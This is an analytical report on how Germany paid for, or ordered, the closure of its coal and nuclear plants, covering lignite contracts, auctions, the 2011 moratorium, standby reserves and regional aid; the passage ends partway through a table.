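Lexxion's *The European Commission’s Opening Decision in the German Lignite Phase-Out Case*, an article based on a legal opinion for LEAG, points out in reply that RWE and LEAG gave up valuable rights under mining law and that the settlement avoided lawsuits. In that view the state was buying out legal claims, and the cost of changing the mines was a normal part of the price.

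The reply is persuasive for costs that the law caused, since a company that agreed to restore a mine in the 2040s did not agree to do it a decade earlier. But it can't justify paying for restoration that LEAG would have had to do at the same time anyway. The special companies make it more likely that the work gets done, whoever provided the money, but they don't solve this problem.

### How stranded LEAG's sites are

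Lausitzer Rundschau's *Leag in Cottbus* reported in September 2026 that LEAG's 2025 accounts show solid profits and that coal has to help finance the company's restructuring until about 2030. This supports the Commission's view that the plants are currently profitable, but it is weak evidence about whether they will be in 2036 or 2039.

The sites may also keep generating power without lignite. In early November 2026, LEAG won seven contracts in the first government tender for long-term power capacity. IWR's *Reiches Kraftwerksstrategie auf dem Prüfstand* (2026), an analysis by a renewable energy news service, reports that six are for converting existing lignite units at Jänschwalde and Boxberg to natural gas. The seventh is for a new plant in Bavaria. The six conversions account for 2,729 megawatts of reliably available capacity, or 53% of the total awarded.

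The average award was about €155,000 per megawatt a year. If LEAG's bids were close to that, the six units would bring in about €420 million a year, more than four times the yearly limit on its coal compensation. This is revenue, not profit, because LEAG has to pay for the conversion and keep the plants available. But a convertible unit is clearly worth more than scrap. The lost-profit formula doesn't deduct what a converted unit earns, so LEAG could receive compensation for closing a lignite unit while the state also pays it to keep the same unit available on gas. A full calculation of LEAG's loss would deduct at least part of the new income, since a unit still burning lignite could not have earned it.

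However, the conversions are far from certain. IWR reported on 3 December that all six units lack the gas connections they need. Jänschwalde needs almost 30 kilometres of new pipeline, and the government has given no completion date for it. The pipeline operator ONTRAS has not yet worked out how the awards for the two sites will affect its network. The tender rules did not require bidders to prove that they had a fuel supply.

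Jendrischik (2026) also reports, in *LEAG-Gaskraftwerke ohne Gasanschluss*, that LEAG is considering liquefied natural gas delivered by rail or lorry. LEAG expects the plants to run for only a few hours a year, but IWR estimates that a single day at full power would take about 15,000 tonnes of gas, or 750 lorry loads. LEAG has until the end of October 2031 to apply for the technical approval its new contracts require, and faces penalties if it doesn't deliver. Jänschwalde has to stop burning lignite at the end of 2028, so it could stand idle for two or three years even if the conversion succeeds.

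## Contract, auction or order: what Germany gained and gave up by negotiating

Germany used three methods to close its coal plants. It negotiated a contract with RWE and LEAG for their lignite plants. It held auctions for hard coal and small lignite plants until 2023, and since then the federal grid regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, has been able to order the owners of such plants to stop burning coal, without compensation. RWE got about four times as much per megawatt as the average auction winner, though part of RWE's compensation was for its mines.

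### How the auctions worked

These were reverse auctions, in which sellers compete to offer the lowest price. Each owner submitted a sealed bid stating the sum per MW it would accept to stop burning coal, and each winner received the amount it had bid. Winners could keep the plant and convert it to gas or biomass, as Scott, Ngo Thuy and colleagues explain in *Coal Phase-Out in Germany* (2022), an analysis for the think tank Agora Energiewende.

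The regulator divided each bid by the plant's average yearly CO2 emissions per MW and accepted the bids with the lowest price per tonne until it had filled the round. Suppose one plant bids €60,000 per MW and emits 4,000 tonnes per MW a year, while another bids €40,000 and emits 2,000 tonnes. The first costs €15 per tonne and the second €20, so the first wins despite its higher bid. This favoured modern plants, which run for more hours and so emit more per MW, even though they emit less for each unit of electricity.

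The table combines figures from the regulator, Scott and colleagues, Frontier Economics' *How (not) to auction the phase-out of coal* (2023) and Enerdata's *Germany awards contract for the closure of Onyx's Zolling coal plant*. The volume awarded in round five is Frontier's total for six rounds minus the volumes for the other five.

| Round | Ceiling per MW | MW offered | MW awarded | Winning bids per MW |
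| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (September 2020) | €165,000 | 4,000 | 4,788 | €6,047 to €150,000 |
| 2 (January 2021) | €155,000 | 1,500 | 1,514 | €0 to €59,000 |
| 3 (April 2021) | €155,000 | 2,481 | 2,133 | €0 to €155,000 |
| 4 (October 2021) | €116,000 | 433 | 532 | €75,000 to €116,000 |
| 5 (2022) | €107,000 | 1,222 | about 1,015 | Up to €107,000 |
| 6 (2022) | €98,000 | 698 | 472 | €98,000 |
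| 7 (2023) | €89,000 | 542 | 280 | €45,000 to €85,200 |

The first five auction rounds cost about €700 million, according to a study by Silvana Tiedemann and Finn Müller-Hansen summarised in the Hertie School's *Coal phase-out auctions have cost Germany only about 700 million euros* (2023). The last two added roughly €60 million to €70 million, bringing the total to about €760 million, or €71,000 per MW.

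Four of the last five rounds attracted less capacity than the regulator wanted. In the third round, every bidder won and the highest bid was at the price ceiling. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of third coal phase-out tendering process* (2021) reports an average price of €102,799, which was 55% more than in the first round.

Frontier Economics thinks the energy crisis caused the shortfalls. Parliament had fixed the ceilings in 2020, when power was cheap, and by 2022 many owners could earn more by staying open. This explains the fifth and sixth rounds better than the third, which took place before the worst of the price rise. Scott and colleagues note that the volume in the third round was unexpectedly large, so there may have been too few sellers.

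### Why Vattenfall sold a five-year-old plant

The most surprising winning bid in the first round was for Vattenfall's Moorburg plant in Hamburg. Its two 800 MW units had opened in 2015, and Vattenfall had to stop selling coal power from them on 1 January 2021.

The regulator does not publish individual prices, but the totals show the most Vattenfall can have received for Moorburg. The first round cost about €317 million, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of first tendering process to reduce the production of electricity* (2020). Scott and colleagues put RWE's share at €216 million, for two plants. That leaves about €101 million for the other nine winning bids. Even if Vattenfall had received all of it, the payment for Moorburg would have been €63,000 per MW, about 4% of the government's benchmark of €1.5 million per MW for investment in a coal plant.

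Scott and colleagues calculate that Vattenfall could have bid much more and still won. They suggest that its owner, the Swedish state, may have wanted the company to get out of coal. The think tank Ember, in *German State Awards €317 Million To Loss-Making Coal Plants*, sees the sale as a sign that even the most efficient coal plants were no longer viable. Both explanations may be right. Moorburg was nearly new, but an owner who expects losses may sell such a plant for a small fraction of what it cost to build. RWE's old lignite units, by contrast, had little or no book value but could still make a large profit.

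The auction rules sometimes made the state pay to close more capacity than it needed. The regulator had to accept each bid in full, so in the first round it took RWE's 794 MW unit at Ibbenbüren when it was only about 6 MW short of its target. RWE received €216 million for this unit and its 764 MW Westfalen unit together. No winning bid exceeded €150,000 per MW, so at least €100 million of that must have been for Ibbenbüren, though the state did get the whole unit closed in return.

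Some winners would probably have closed anyway. Srivastav and Zaehringer (2024), in *The economics of coal phaseouts*, note that first-round winners had only about a month to stop, which suited owners who had already decided to close. Scott and colleagues estimate a coal plant's fixed running costs at €30,000 to €50,000 per MW a year. The average first-round payment of €66,259 per MW would have covered about one to two years of these costs, so an owner could have kept a loss-making plant open just to enter the auction. Scott and colleagues think a few owners may have done so, but consider it risky.

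### Why the threat of unpaid closure lowers bids

The lowest payment an owner will accept depends on what the plant would earn by staying open. Suppose a plant earns a profit of €15,000 per MW a year. If it could otherwise run until the end of 2038, closing at the end of 2022 would cost its owner 16 years of profit, or €240,000 per MW before discounting. If the owner instead expected an order to close without payment at the end of 2027, closing at the end of 2022 would cost only five years of profit, or €75,000 per MW.

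Owners will still try to get more than their minimum. An owner that would accept €75,000 might bid €110,000 if it thinks its rivals will do the same. But an owner that loses faces a lower ceiling in the next round, and may end up with nothing if the auctions stop before it wins. In the second round, no winner got more than €59,000 per MW, although the ceiling was €155,000. Business Recorder's *Germany awards second round of permits to close hard coal plants* attributes the low bids to the end of compensation after 2027. Scott and colleagues think bidders also doubted that there would be a third round.

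The threat of a closure order can bring owners to an auction, but it has less effect on those who don't expect to be next. The regulator orders the oldest plants to close first, and owners who invested enough in modernisation between 2010 and 2019 can have up to three years taken off a plant's official age. Before the fifth round, a shortfall in an auction did not lead to any closure orders, so bidders in the third round faced no immediate threat. They also had little competition, so some got the maximum price.

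### Closure without payment

The regulator has ordered three plants with a combined capacity of 1.4 gigawatts to stop burning coal, each time because an auction had fallen short of its target. One belonged to the carmaker Volkswagen, which planned to shut it earlier than the order required, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany continues coal exit auctions amid energy crisis*. The order therefore probably cost Volkswagen very little.

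The order to EnBW, another large power company, was more serious. The final auction fell 262 MW short, and the regulator filled the gap by banning coal at an EnBW unit of nearly 780 MW, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of final coal phase-out tendering process* (2023). If EnBW had bid the ceiling price for this unit, it would probably have won about €69 million. Not bidding may have been the better option, because owners of coal plants that also supply heat can claim a bonus for replacing them with gas-fired ones only if they stay out of the auctions.

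Owners get 30 months' notice of an order, which gives them time to adapt and makes a successful legal claim less likely. Scott and colleagues argue that Germany also needed to offer compensation before it could safely force anyone to close. An owner who ignored the auctions is in a weaker position to complain about closing without compensation.

Since the auctions ended, the Bundesnetzagentur has not had to issue any orders, because enough plants have left the market. So there is still little evidence of how owners would react if the state relied on orders alone.

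### How much more lignite cost

The European Commission's decision on RWE lists each unit's closure date and capacity, so readers can compare the payments per MW.

| Method | Capacity | Payment | Payment per MW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contract with RWE | 8,812 MW | €2.6 billion | €295,000 |
| Contract with LEAG | 6,662 MW | Up to €1.75 billion | Up to €263,000 |
| Auctions, all seven rounds | 10,700 MW | About €0.76 billion | About €71,000 |
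| Orders | 1,400 MW | Nothing | Nothing |

RWE's average compensation per MW was far above the highest auction ceiling, €165,000 per MW. Discounted to 2020 at 7.5%, RWE's instalments were worth about €207,000 per MW, still almost three times the auction average.

The main problem with this comparison is that the lignite payments also cover mines. The government's consultants estimated that early closure would add €1.9 billion to €2.3 billion to RWE's mining costs. If they were right, only €0.3 billion to €0.7 billion was left for the power plants, or €34,000 to €79,000 per MW, which is similar to what hard coal owners got. But the Commission doubted the consultants' estimate.

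Lignite plants also have cheaper fuel, so they usually run for more hours and earn more per MW. But the lignite companies had much more time, which should have made their plants cheaper to close. First-round auction winners had to stop within weeks, while LEAG can run some units until 2038.

A comparison per tonne of CO2 might be fairer to lignite, which emits more. Tiedemann and Müller-Hansen estimate that the first five auctions could save about 300 million tonnes, at just over €2 per tonne. Germany told the Commission that it could not give such a figure for RWE, because its revised calculation covered only some of the plants.

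### Why Germany negotiated over lignite

Lignite plants depend on neighbouring mines, and RWE and LEAG owned almost all of them, so an auction was not realistic. Srivastav and Zaehringer explain why the number of owners matters. An owner knows much better than the government what closing will cost and has a reason to exaggerate it. In an auction with many bidders, an owner who exaggerates may lose to a rival, but with only two big sellers that risk is small.

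A government that negotiates has to judge the owners' claims itself. Like Germany, the Canadian province of Alberta negotiated. It dealt with three private coal companies and set aside a little over 1 billion Canadian dollars. Where there are too few owners for an auction, Srivastav and Zaehringer suggest rewarding them for scrapping or converting their plants. Chile, for example, offered loans for renewable energy in return for scrapping coal plants.

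Germany also considered a minimum carbon price. Britain introduced one in 2013 and pushed out much of its coal power without paying the owners. The German government thought the right price would be hard to set, because plants would stay open too long if it was too low and many might close at once if it was too high. A minimum price would also have raised costs for German industry.

The government rejected unpaid closure from 2020 because it would have been a "stronger interference" with the owners' property rights. This is true, but it doesn't show that unpaid closure would have been illegal. Parliament accepted the same kind of interference for hard coal from 2027. Germany could have offered the lignite companies a similar choice between a payment now and an unpaid order later. The mines would have made the timetable harder to plan, but they didn't rule out such an offer.

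### What the state got for its money

RWE and LEAG gave up the right to challenge the coal exit in court or through arbitration, an obvious attraction for Germany after the long nuclear lawsuits. No similar dispute with the lignite companies has followed.

The waiver was still expensive if the government bought it mainly to avoid a lawsuit. RWE put its loss at €8.7 billion, so its €2.6 billion in compensation was about 30% of what it might have claimed. Vattenfall also settled for about 30% of its arbitration claim, but it had already won twice at the Constitutional Court, whereas RWE had not won any case over coal. The nuclear lawsuits didn't reopen any reactors or delay the closing dates, so the coal waiver protected the state's budget more than it protected the exit.

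The part of the waiver covering arbitration mattered mainly for LEAG, which has a Czech owner. EU law made this part's value doubtful from early on, for the same reasons as in Vattenfall's case.

The government also wanted predictable closing dates, partly so that other companies would know when to build new capacity. RWE kept to the schedule, which is good evidence that the contract worked. It closed Neurath A on 1 April 2022, five weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, although the unit could have made a lot of money by staying open.

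Other dates have moved, most of all in RWE's 2022 agreement, because the contract allows changes if both sides agree. In August 2026 Reuters reported that the delay to the government's coal review was adding to expectations that some plants would run longer. trend.at's *Deutsche RWE hält an Kohleausstieg 2030 fest* (2026) reports that RWE's chief executive, Markus Krebber, answered that the contract clearly settles the 2030 exit, though he expects three units to spend three years in reserve. The contract makes it harder for the government to change the date alone, but both sides could still agree on a later one.

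Another aim was social peace. The Coal Commission's plan had broad support, but the closure law had less, passing the Bundestag by 314 votes to 237. Scott and colleagues say the most important difference between the two was that the Commission wanted capacity to fall steadily, while the law leaves over 6 gigawatts of lignite to close in 2038. So the deal with the companies departed from the compromise it was supposed to carry out. It avoided a fight with the owners, but calm in the coal regions was probably due in large part to the €40 billion in regional aid.

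### The option to close plants early

The government also kept an option to close plants due to shut after 2030 up to three years early without raising the agreed compensation. The 2022 agreement with RWE went much further, with the company giving up almost half the remaining life of its three newest units for the same €2.6 billion. In return, RWE got the money faster, which was worth roughly €80 million to €180 million, and could keep selling power from two older units during the energy crisis. The government clearly benefited here from negotiating with a company that was willing to cooperate.

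But the agreement also suggests that the state may have paid too much for the 2038 exit. If RWE was willing to give up the years from 2030 to 2038 so cheaply, it may not have expected much profit from them. RWE also had other reasons to leave early. Scott and colleagues describe strong investor pressure on listed power companies to get rid of coal.

The option still matters for LEAG, which has five units totalling 3,872 MW due to close after 2030. Closing them three years early would not raise the €1.75 billion ceiling, but it might increase what LEAG actually receives. Part of its compensation depends on whether a closed unit would have made a profit in the years after closure. For a unit that closes in 2035 instead of 2038, this test would cover earlier years, when lignite is more likely to be profitable.

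### Whether Germany simply paid for consent

If the Commission was right that Germany could have closed RWE's plants on the same dates without paying compensation, Germany paid the whole €2.6 billion for RWE's consent. Even if a court had awarded RWE the full €570 million book value of its two newest units, the other €2 billion or so would still need a different justification. The extra mining costs could justify it, but only if the state had to pay for those too.

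Paying for consent can be reasonable when the law is uncertain. In 2020 no court had ruled on a coal exit without compensation, and the government had recently lost badly in court over nuclear power. By negotiating, it also got things that an order could not provide, such as RWE's cooperation in 2022. But these benefits were hard to value in 2020, and the 2022 agreement was partly luck. Given what the government knew when it agreed to the sum, it probably paid more than it needed to.

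The way the government negotiated made this more likely. Critics of the coal exit complained that it had published no formula for the lignite payments, Scott and colleagues report. The regulator also kept individual bids secret in the auctions, but those bidders had to compete. The lignite operators faced no competing bids, and outsiders could not check how their payments were calculated. Parliament had already written the sums into law by the time it approved the contract in January 2021.

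The Lippendorf power station shows how much compensation can depend on the owner's plans. LEAG and EnBW each own one of its two 875 MW units, and both units must close by the end of 2035. LEAG's compensation covers its unit, while EnBW gets nothing because it had not planned to run its own beyond that date. This is a logical way to measure loss, but it gives owners a reason to claim they would have kept their plants open for decades.

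The Commission's review made up for some of these weaknesses by forcing Germany to produce a better calculation for RWE and to make part of LEAG's payment depend on later prices. But the Commission was checking whether the companies would get more than they had lost, not whether they would have agreed to less.

Critics also argue that the fixed dates protected plants that rising carbon prices would have closed. The price of emitting a tonne of CO2 rose from about €15 when the Coal Commission first met in 2018 to over €80 by early 2022. Owners can still close plants before the fixed dates, though LEAG would give up its lost-profit payment for any unit it closed early. Scott and colleagues point out that each closure can raise power prices and running hours for the remaining plants, so LEAG's last units could become more profitable as other coal plants close.

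## Stops that could be reversed: the 2011 moratorium and the coal reserves

Germany's closure payments went to the owners of plants that would never run again. In a pause, the owner may be able to restart what was stopped, and has to decide whether to keep paying for staff and upkeep in the meantime. Germany has also stopped plants in ways that could be reversed. In March 2011 it stopped its oldest reactors for three months and offered the owners nothing. From 2016 it paid lignite companies to take plants off the market but keep them ready to run.

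### The three-month nuclear moratorium

Chancellor Merkel announced the moratorium on 14 March 2011, three days after the Fukushima accident began. At first she described it as suspending the recent law extending the reactors' lives, and said this required no new law. The Bundestag's research service, in *„Moratorium“ der Verlängerung der Laufzeit von Kernkraftwerken* (2011), pointed out that a German government cannot suspend an act of parliament and could only use its supervisory powers against individual plants. The opposition Social Democrats offered to help pass a shutdown law the following week, but Merkel declined because she thought the existing law was enough.

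The government relied on section 19(3) of the Atomic Energy Act, which lets the supervisory authority order a plant to stop temporarily when it breaks the law or its licence, or when radiation from it could endanger life, health or property. Nobody had accused the reactors of breaking their licences, so the orders depended on there being a danger. Lawyers disagreed about whether a suspected danger was enough, and whether the authority needed new facts or only a new view of known ones. The research service left both questions open, but said the authority had to examine each plant separately and prove the danger.

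State ministries issued the orders on instructions from the federal government. Five reactors stopped between 16 and 18 March: EnBW's Neckarwestheim 1 and Philippsburg 1, E.ON's Isar 1 and Unterweser, and RWE's Biblis A. Three others were already offline. Biblis B was down for maintenance, and Brunsbüttel and Krümmel had been out of service for repairs almost continuously since 2007.

None of the eight reactors restarted. According to Öko-Institut (2011), the government decided on 30 May, almost three weeks before the moratorium ended, to close them all for good. The orders for Biblis expired on 18 June and the permanent exit law took effect on 6 August, so for seven weeks neither was in force. Wieland (2014) notes in *Verfassungsfragen der Energiewende* that RWE still left Biblis A off. RWE had little reason to restart it, because a maintenance outage was scheduled from 17 June until the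 end of January 2012. The other owners would have had to restart old reactors for a few weeks against the wishes of a government that had already decided to close them.

### Why the Biblis orders were unlawful

RWE complied with the orders but sued on 1 April 2011. When the orders expired, it asked the Higher Administrative Court of Hesse to declare that they had been unlawful. The court agreed to hear the case because RWE seriously intended to claim damages, and it ruled in RWE's favour on 27 February 2013.

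The court ruled the Biblis closure unlawful partly because Hesse's environment ministry had not given RWE a proper chance to comment before it issued the orders. News reports such as World Nuclear News' *Court rules Biblis closure unlawful* gave this reason, but the court also had a second, which would have been enough on its own. According to the Hessischer Landtag's *Bericht des Untersuchungsausschusses 19/1* (2016), the report of a state parliament inquiry, the court found that the conditions of section 19(3) were not met, that the ministry had not used its discretion properly and that the orders were disproportionate.

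The second reason matters more to anyone planning a similar stop. A ministry can fix a missing hearing by delaying its order a few days to hold one, but on the court's reasoning, Hesse could not lawfully have issued the same orders even after hearing RWE.

The Federal Administrative Court dismissed Hesse's appeals in January 2014. It called the missing hearing a "substantial procedural error", according to World Nuclear News' *German nuclear shutdown unlawful*. This error was enough to decide the case, so the court did not have to settle how much danger section 19(3) requires. The Federal Constitutional Court did not review the moratorium, because the complaints before it concerned only the permanent exit law.

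Hesse spent €1,091 on outside legal advice in the two days before the orders went out. The state government estimated in the Hessischer Landtag's *Gerichts- und Anwaltskosten aus den Biblis-Urteilen* that losing the two cases cost it about €3 million in court and lawyers' fees. The state wanted to check whether the federal government should pay instead.

### Why owners who had not sued at once lost

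The ruling allowed RWE to seek damages in the civil courts, and EnBW and E.ON tried to rely on it for their own claims. RWE claimed €235 million, EnBW €261 million and E.ON €380 million, according to DW's *EnBW loses nuclear damages case* (2016).

A court in Bonn dismissed EnBW's claim in April 2016 because the company had not used every legal means to prevent the damage. This was easy to prove because EnBW had said in an April 2011 press release that it doubted the moratorium was legal but would not contest it in court. A court in Hanover dismissed E.ON's claim for the same reason in July 2016.

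This rule makes sense because, in German administrative law, a suit against an order normally suspends the order until the court decides, unless the authority has made it immediately enforceable. A company that sues at once may therefore entirely avoid a loss that, three years later, it could only ask taxpayers to cover.

But the rule also punishes companies for cooperating. The state of Baden-Württemberg owned 45% of EnBW, so a lawsuit would have set the company against one of its main shareholders. E.ON and Vattenfall doubted that the orders were legal but chose to fight the permanent exit law, which mattered much more to them. When a stop lasts only three months, a company has little time to choose between good relations with the government and its right to damages.

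RWE had the strongest claim, and DW's sources thought it had a fair chance of settling for a smaller sum. But no court awarded damages for the moratorium. The companies probably gave up the remaining suits in the nuclear waste deal of late 2016, in which they agreed to pay about €24 billion and the state took over storing the waste. If so, the 2021 settlement had no moratorium suits left to resolve and put no value on the three-month shutdown.

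### What three months at Biblis were worth

The maintenance schedule makes it possible to estimate what RWE lost. Without the order, Biblis A could have run for 91 days until its outage began on 17 June. Biblis B was not due back until 22 May, so the order cost it only 27 days. Using the capacities given by World Nuclear News and assuming full power:

- Biblis A: 1,167 MW × 24 hours × 91 days = about 2.5 TWh
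- Biblis B: 1,240 MW × 24 hours × 27 days = about 0.8 TWh

RWE's claim of €235 million therefore comes to about €70 for each MWh it could not produce. Wholesale electricity cost only about €51 per MWh in Germany in 2011, and RWE also saved fuel by not running. Counting the loss at Biblis B until the exit law took effect on 6 August raises the total to 4.8 TWh and lowers the claim to about €49 per MWh, still close to the full wholesale price. The claim looks high, though RWE may have sold its electricity in advance at higher prices or included other costs. Analysts expected a claim of about €187 million, according to Power Magazine's *Forced Closure of Nuclear Plant Is Unlawful, German Supreme Court Rules*.

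A reactor that stood still for three months kept its unused residual electricity volume and could produce that electricity later, in practice at the end of its life. Biblis A was expected to run until 2019, so the moratorium would have postponed three months' profit by about eight years. At the 7.5% discount rate Germany first used for lignite, that delay reduces the profit's value by about 44%. So if the reactors had restarted, RWE would have lost less than half of the profit for those months, plus whatever it spent on staff and upkeep while they were idle.

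The permanent exit law turned this delay into a full loss and left RWE with more unusable electricity volume, for which the 2021 settlement paid €33.22 per MWh. The settlement may therefore have paid RWE up to about €110 million for electricity that the moratorium had stopped it from producing, without mentioning the moratorium.

### Paying lignite plants to stand by

In 2016 parliament moved eight lignite units, totalling 2.7 gigawatts, into a standby reserve. Each was to stand by for four years and then close for good. Five belonged to RWE, two to Vattenfall (which soon sold them to LEAG's owners) and one to the mining company Mibrag. The first unit left the market in October 2016 and the last two in October 2019. The main aim was to cut emissions in time for Germany's 2020 climate target, and extra security of supply was a secondary benefit.

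Units in the reserve could not sell electricity on the market. If the grid operators called on one, it had to be ready within ten days and at full power within another 24 hours. The European Commission approved the scheme in May 2016 at an estimated cost of €1.6 billion, which consumers paid through their grid charges.

The €1.6 billion comes to about €593,000 per MW, or €148,000 per MW for each year of standby. It covered both the standby period and the closure, since the owners received no separate payment when the units closed. Even so, it was an expensive way to retire old plants. RWE later received about half as much per MW, €295,000, for closing its plants under the coal law, and part of that was for its mines.

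The law set the yearly payment for each unit with a formula, which in slightly simplified form is:

Payment = (P + R – V – C × A) × E + (H + S – F)

| Term | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| P | Price of electricity for that year on the futures market, per MWh |
| R | Other income per MWh, from helping to balance the grid, producing more in expensive hours and selling heat |
| V | Cost of fuel and other materials per MWh |
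| C × A | Tonnes of CO2 per MWh, times the price of an emission allowance |
| E | Electricity the unit used to produce in a year, in MWh |
| H | Cost of getting the unit ready for standby |
| S | Fixed costs on standby, such as staff and maintenance |
| F | Fixed costs in normal operation |

The first part is the income the unit would have earned after its variable costs. The second part is meant to adjust for the difference between the fixed costs of standing by and of running. If it is negative, the law sets it to zero, so the owner keeps any savings.

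Suppose a unit used to produce 2 million MWh a year and earned €10 per MWh after variable costs, or €20 million. Its fixed costs were €18 million, leaving a profit of €2 million. On standby it costs €10 million a year, plus €1 million for preparation. The second part of the formula is then minus €7 million, which the law treats as zero. The owner gets €20 million, spends €11 million and keeps €9 million, which is €7 million more than it would have earned by running the unit. If the law counted the negative value, the payment would be €13 million and the owner would keep €2 million, the same as its profit from running the unit.

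The law took its electricity and carbon prices from futures trading between October 2014 and September 2015. This made the payments predictable, but they did not adjust to later changes in the market.

### The reserve in the 2022 energy crisis

Grid operators had never needed the reserve before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. By then three of the eight units had finished their four years in reserve and closed, two of them only months earlier. Another three were due to close at the end of September 2022.

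In July 2022 parliament passed a law that kept the remaining five units, with about 1.9 gigawatts, available for longer. From October their owners could sell electricity on the market again for most of the period until the end of March 2024. The economy minister had announced the plan in June, so the units took over three months to return, rather than ten days. Part of the delay was legal, but running a plant around the clock for a whole winter can also require a larger crew than starting it for a short emergency.

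The crisis also revealed a gap in the original deal, which gave the state no share of the profit if the plants restarted. The state had paid the owners to keep the plants able to restart and for the market income they gave up, calculated at 2015 prices. When it let the plants return, the owners could sell at crisis prices, limited only by the temporary cap on power producers' revenue.

### Deferred closure under the coal law

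The 2020 coal law used the same idea on a smaller scale. In deferred closure, as the law calls it, a unit leaves the market, stands by for one to four years and then closes permanently. The original schedule assigned three units to standby: LEAG's Jänschwalde A for three years, LEAG's Jänschwalde B for one, and an RWE unit at Niederaußem for four.

The payment is separate from the €4.35 billion for closing the lignite plants. It follows much the same formula as the 2016 reserve, so most of it covers forgone profit and the rest covers extra fixed costs. Compensating for forgone profit is reasonable only if the unit could otherwise have sold electricity at a profit during those years.

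### The undecided reserve for 2030 to 2033

RWE's last three lignite units are due to leave the market in March 2030, and the government can keep them in reserve until the end of 2033. It was supposed to decide whether to do so with the coal report, which it has postponed. Seyfferth (2026) reports in *Braunkohleausstieg 2030* that the decision will not come before 2027.

The government has good reason to wait for the results of this year's power plant tenders before deciding on a coal reserve. It wants 11 gigawatts of new capacity on the grid by the end of 2031, and the need for a reserve depends heavily on whether those plants arrive on time. RWE's chief executive, Markus Krebber, said in August that the first new plants could be ready in 2029 and 2030, according to trend.at. But if the decision comes in mid-2027, RWE will have less than three years to plan its staff and mining for a reserve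 that may not exist.

Nobody has published a price for the reserve. Börse Online reported on 11 August that Jochen Ott, who leads the Social Democratic opposition in North Rhine-Westphalia, had complained that its cost was still completely unclear. The three units have a capacity of about 3 gigawatts and would stand by for three and three-quarter years. At the 2016 reserve's rate of €148,000 per MW a year, this would cost roughly €1.7 billion.

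That is probably too much, because most of the 2016 payment was for lost profits. RWE has already agreed to stop selling electricity from these units in March 2030 for no additional compensation. If it does, a reserve takes no profit away from it, and the state should only have to pay for keeping the units ready. Scott and colleagues estimate the fixed running costs of a hard coal plant at €30,000 to €50,000 per MW a year. At that rate, the reserve would cost €340 million to €560 million. The true figure could be higher, because a lignite plant also needs a mine that can supply it at short notice.

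The energy crisis linked to the war in Iran has made the decision more political. The economy ministry did not give the crisis as a reason for the delay, but at the end of August it was considering greater use of coal plants already in reserve to bring down high electricity prices, according to *Ministerium prüft stärkere Nutzung von Kohlekraftwerken* (2026). A plant kept only to prevent blackouts may hardly ever run. Using it to lower prices as well would require a different contract, because it would run much more often and need more staff and coal.

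Pressure to keep the plants open has grown since then. *Kohleausstieg 2030* (Breitkopf, 2026) reports that energy experts have urged politicians to withdraw the early lignite exit. North Rhine-Westphalia has commissioned a new study of the 2030 date, according to *NRW-Landesregierung gibt im Ringen um den Kohleausstieg 2030 neues Gutachten in Auftrag* (Rundschau Online, 2026). The far-right AfD, which led national polls in August, wants to reverse the coal and nuclear exits entirely, according to Reuters. If expensive gas makes lignite very profitable again, RWE will also have less reason to accept a payment that covers only the plants' upkeep.

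### Valuing a stop that may end

When a plant closes permanently, its owner can dismiss staff, sell equipment and stop maintenance, and a fair estimate of the owner's loss deducts these savings. During a temporary stop, the owner has to keep spending money if it wants to restart. Its loss is therefore the profit it misses during the stop, plus the cost of restarting, minus whatever it saves by not running and whatever profit it can recover later. Biblis could have recovered profit later because its reactors kept their electricity volumes. A lignite plant with a fixed closing date can't, because the date doesn't move to make up for years on standby.

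An owner will keep a stopped plant ready only if a restart is likely enough to justify the upkeep. Suppose upkeep costs €12 million a year, the stop lasts two years, and the plant would earn €120 million after a restart. Ignoring discounting, spending €24 million on upkeep is worthwhile only if the chance of a restart is above 20%. If the owner thinks the chance is 10%, it will let the plant decay. If the government still wants the option of restarting the plant, it then has to pay for at least part of the upkeep. The German government did so in the lignite reserve but not during the nuclear moratorium, when it soon stopped wanting the reactors back.

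Uncertainty about when a stop will end can add to its cost. Suppose that keeping a full crew costs €1 million a month, while dismissing it and later hiring and training a new one costs €6 million. For a three-month stop, the owner should keep the crew. For a stop that will certainly last two years, the owner should let them go, which costs €6 million instead of €24 million. But if the government announces a three-month stop and then extends it seven times by three months, the owner may keep the crew throughout and spend €24 million, which is €18 million more than if the government had announced a two-year stop at the start.

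The German formulas don't cover open-ended stops, because the law fixed the length of each standby period in advance. The 2011 orders also had a fixed end date, but owners could infer very little from it about when, or whether, their reactors would run again. To pay fairly for an open-ended stop, a government would need to cover upkeep for as long as it wants the owner to stay ready to restart, and give the owner enough notice to wind down before those payments end.

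## Aid to coal regions and workers

Like the plants' owners, the workers, suppliers and towns that relied on Germany's coal mines and power stations stood to lose from the closures. They had no property right that could force the state to pay, but the federal government still offered up to €41.09 billion for the coal regions by 2038 and up to €4.81 billion for older coal workers.

### How the regional aid works

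The commonly cited €40 billion is for the three lignite regions of Lusatia, the Rhineland and Central Germany (the area around Leipzig and Halle). The Investment Act for Coal Regions, which took effect in August 2020, adds €1.09 billion for struggling places with hard coal plants and for the former lignite area around Helmstedt.

The states and the federal government each spend part of the money, according to the government's progress report to parliament (Bundesregierung 2025). The states get up to €15.09 billion in grants and choose the projects themselves. Under the 2019 bill, they must cover at least 10% of each project's cost. The federal government spends the other €26 billion on its own projects, such as railways, trunk roads and research institutes. It has also promised to create 5,000 jobs in federal agencies in the coal regions by the end of 2028.

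The grants can pay for nine kinds of investment: business sites and similar infrastructure, transport, public welfare, urban development, broadband, tourism, research, climate protection and nature conservation. They can't subsidise a company's own investment, such as building a factory. No part of the programme could do so until August 2024, when the government changed the rules of STARK, a €2.8 billion federal scheme that otherwise pays mainly for staff and expertise.

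All these sums are ceilings, but they are hard to cut. The agreement governing the grants, Bund und Länder (2020), cites a Constitutional Court ruling as requiring later budgets to respect the €26 billion commitment.

The EU's Just Transition Fund, worth €19.3 billion, also supports regions that are giving up fossil fuels. About €2.5 billion of it goes to Germany's four lignite states. The German government counts some of this money towards its own programme, so adding the two totals would count part of the aid twice. The European Court of Auditors criticised the EU for setting up the fund without first working out how much the regions needed.

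### Two million euros per job

Roughly 20,000 people worked directly in lignite mines and power stations when the Coal Commission met. The table shows each region's aid divided by its share of those jobs.

| Region | Grants to states | Federal projects | Direct lignite jobs | Aid per direct job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lusatia | €6.0 billion | €11.2 billion | about 8,000 | €2.2 million |
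| Rhineland | €5.2 billion | €9.6 billion | about 10,000 | €1.5 million |
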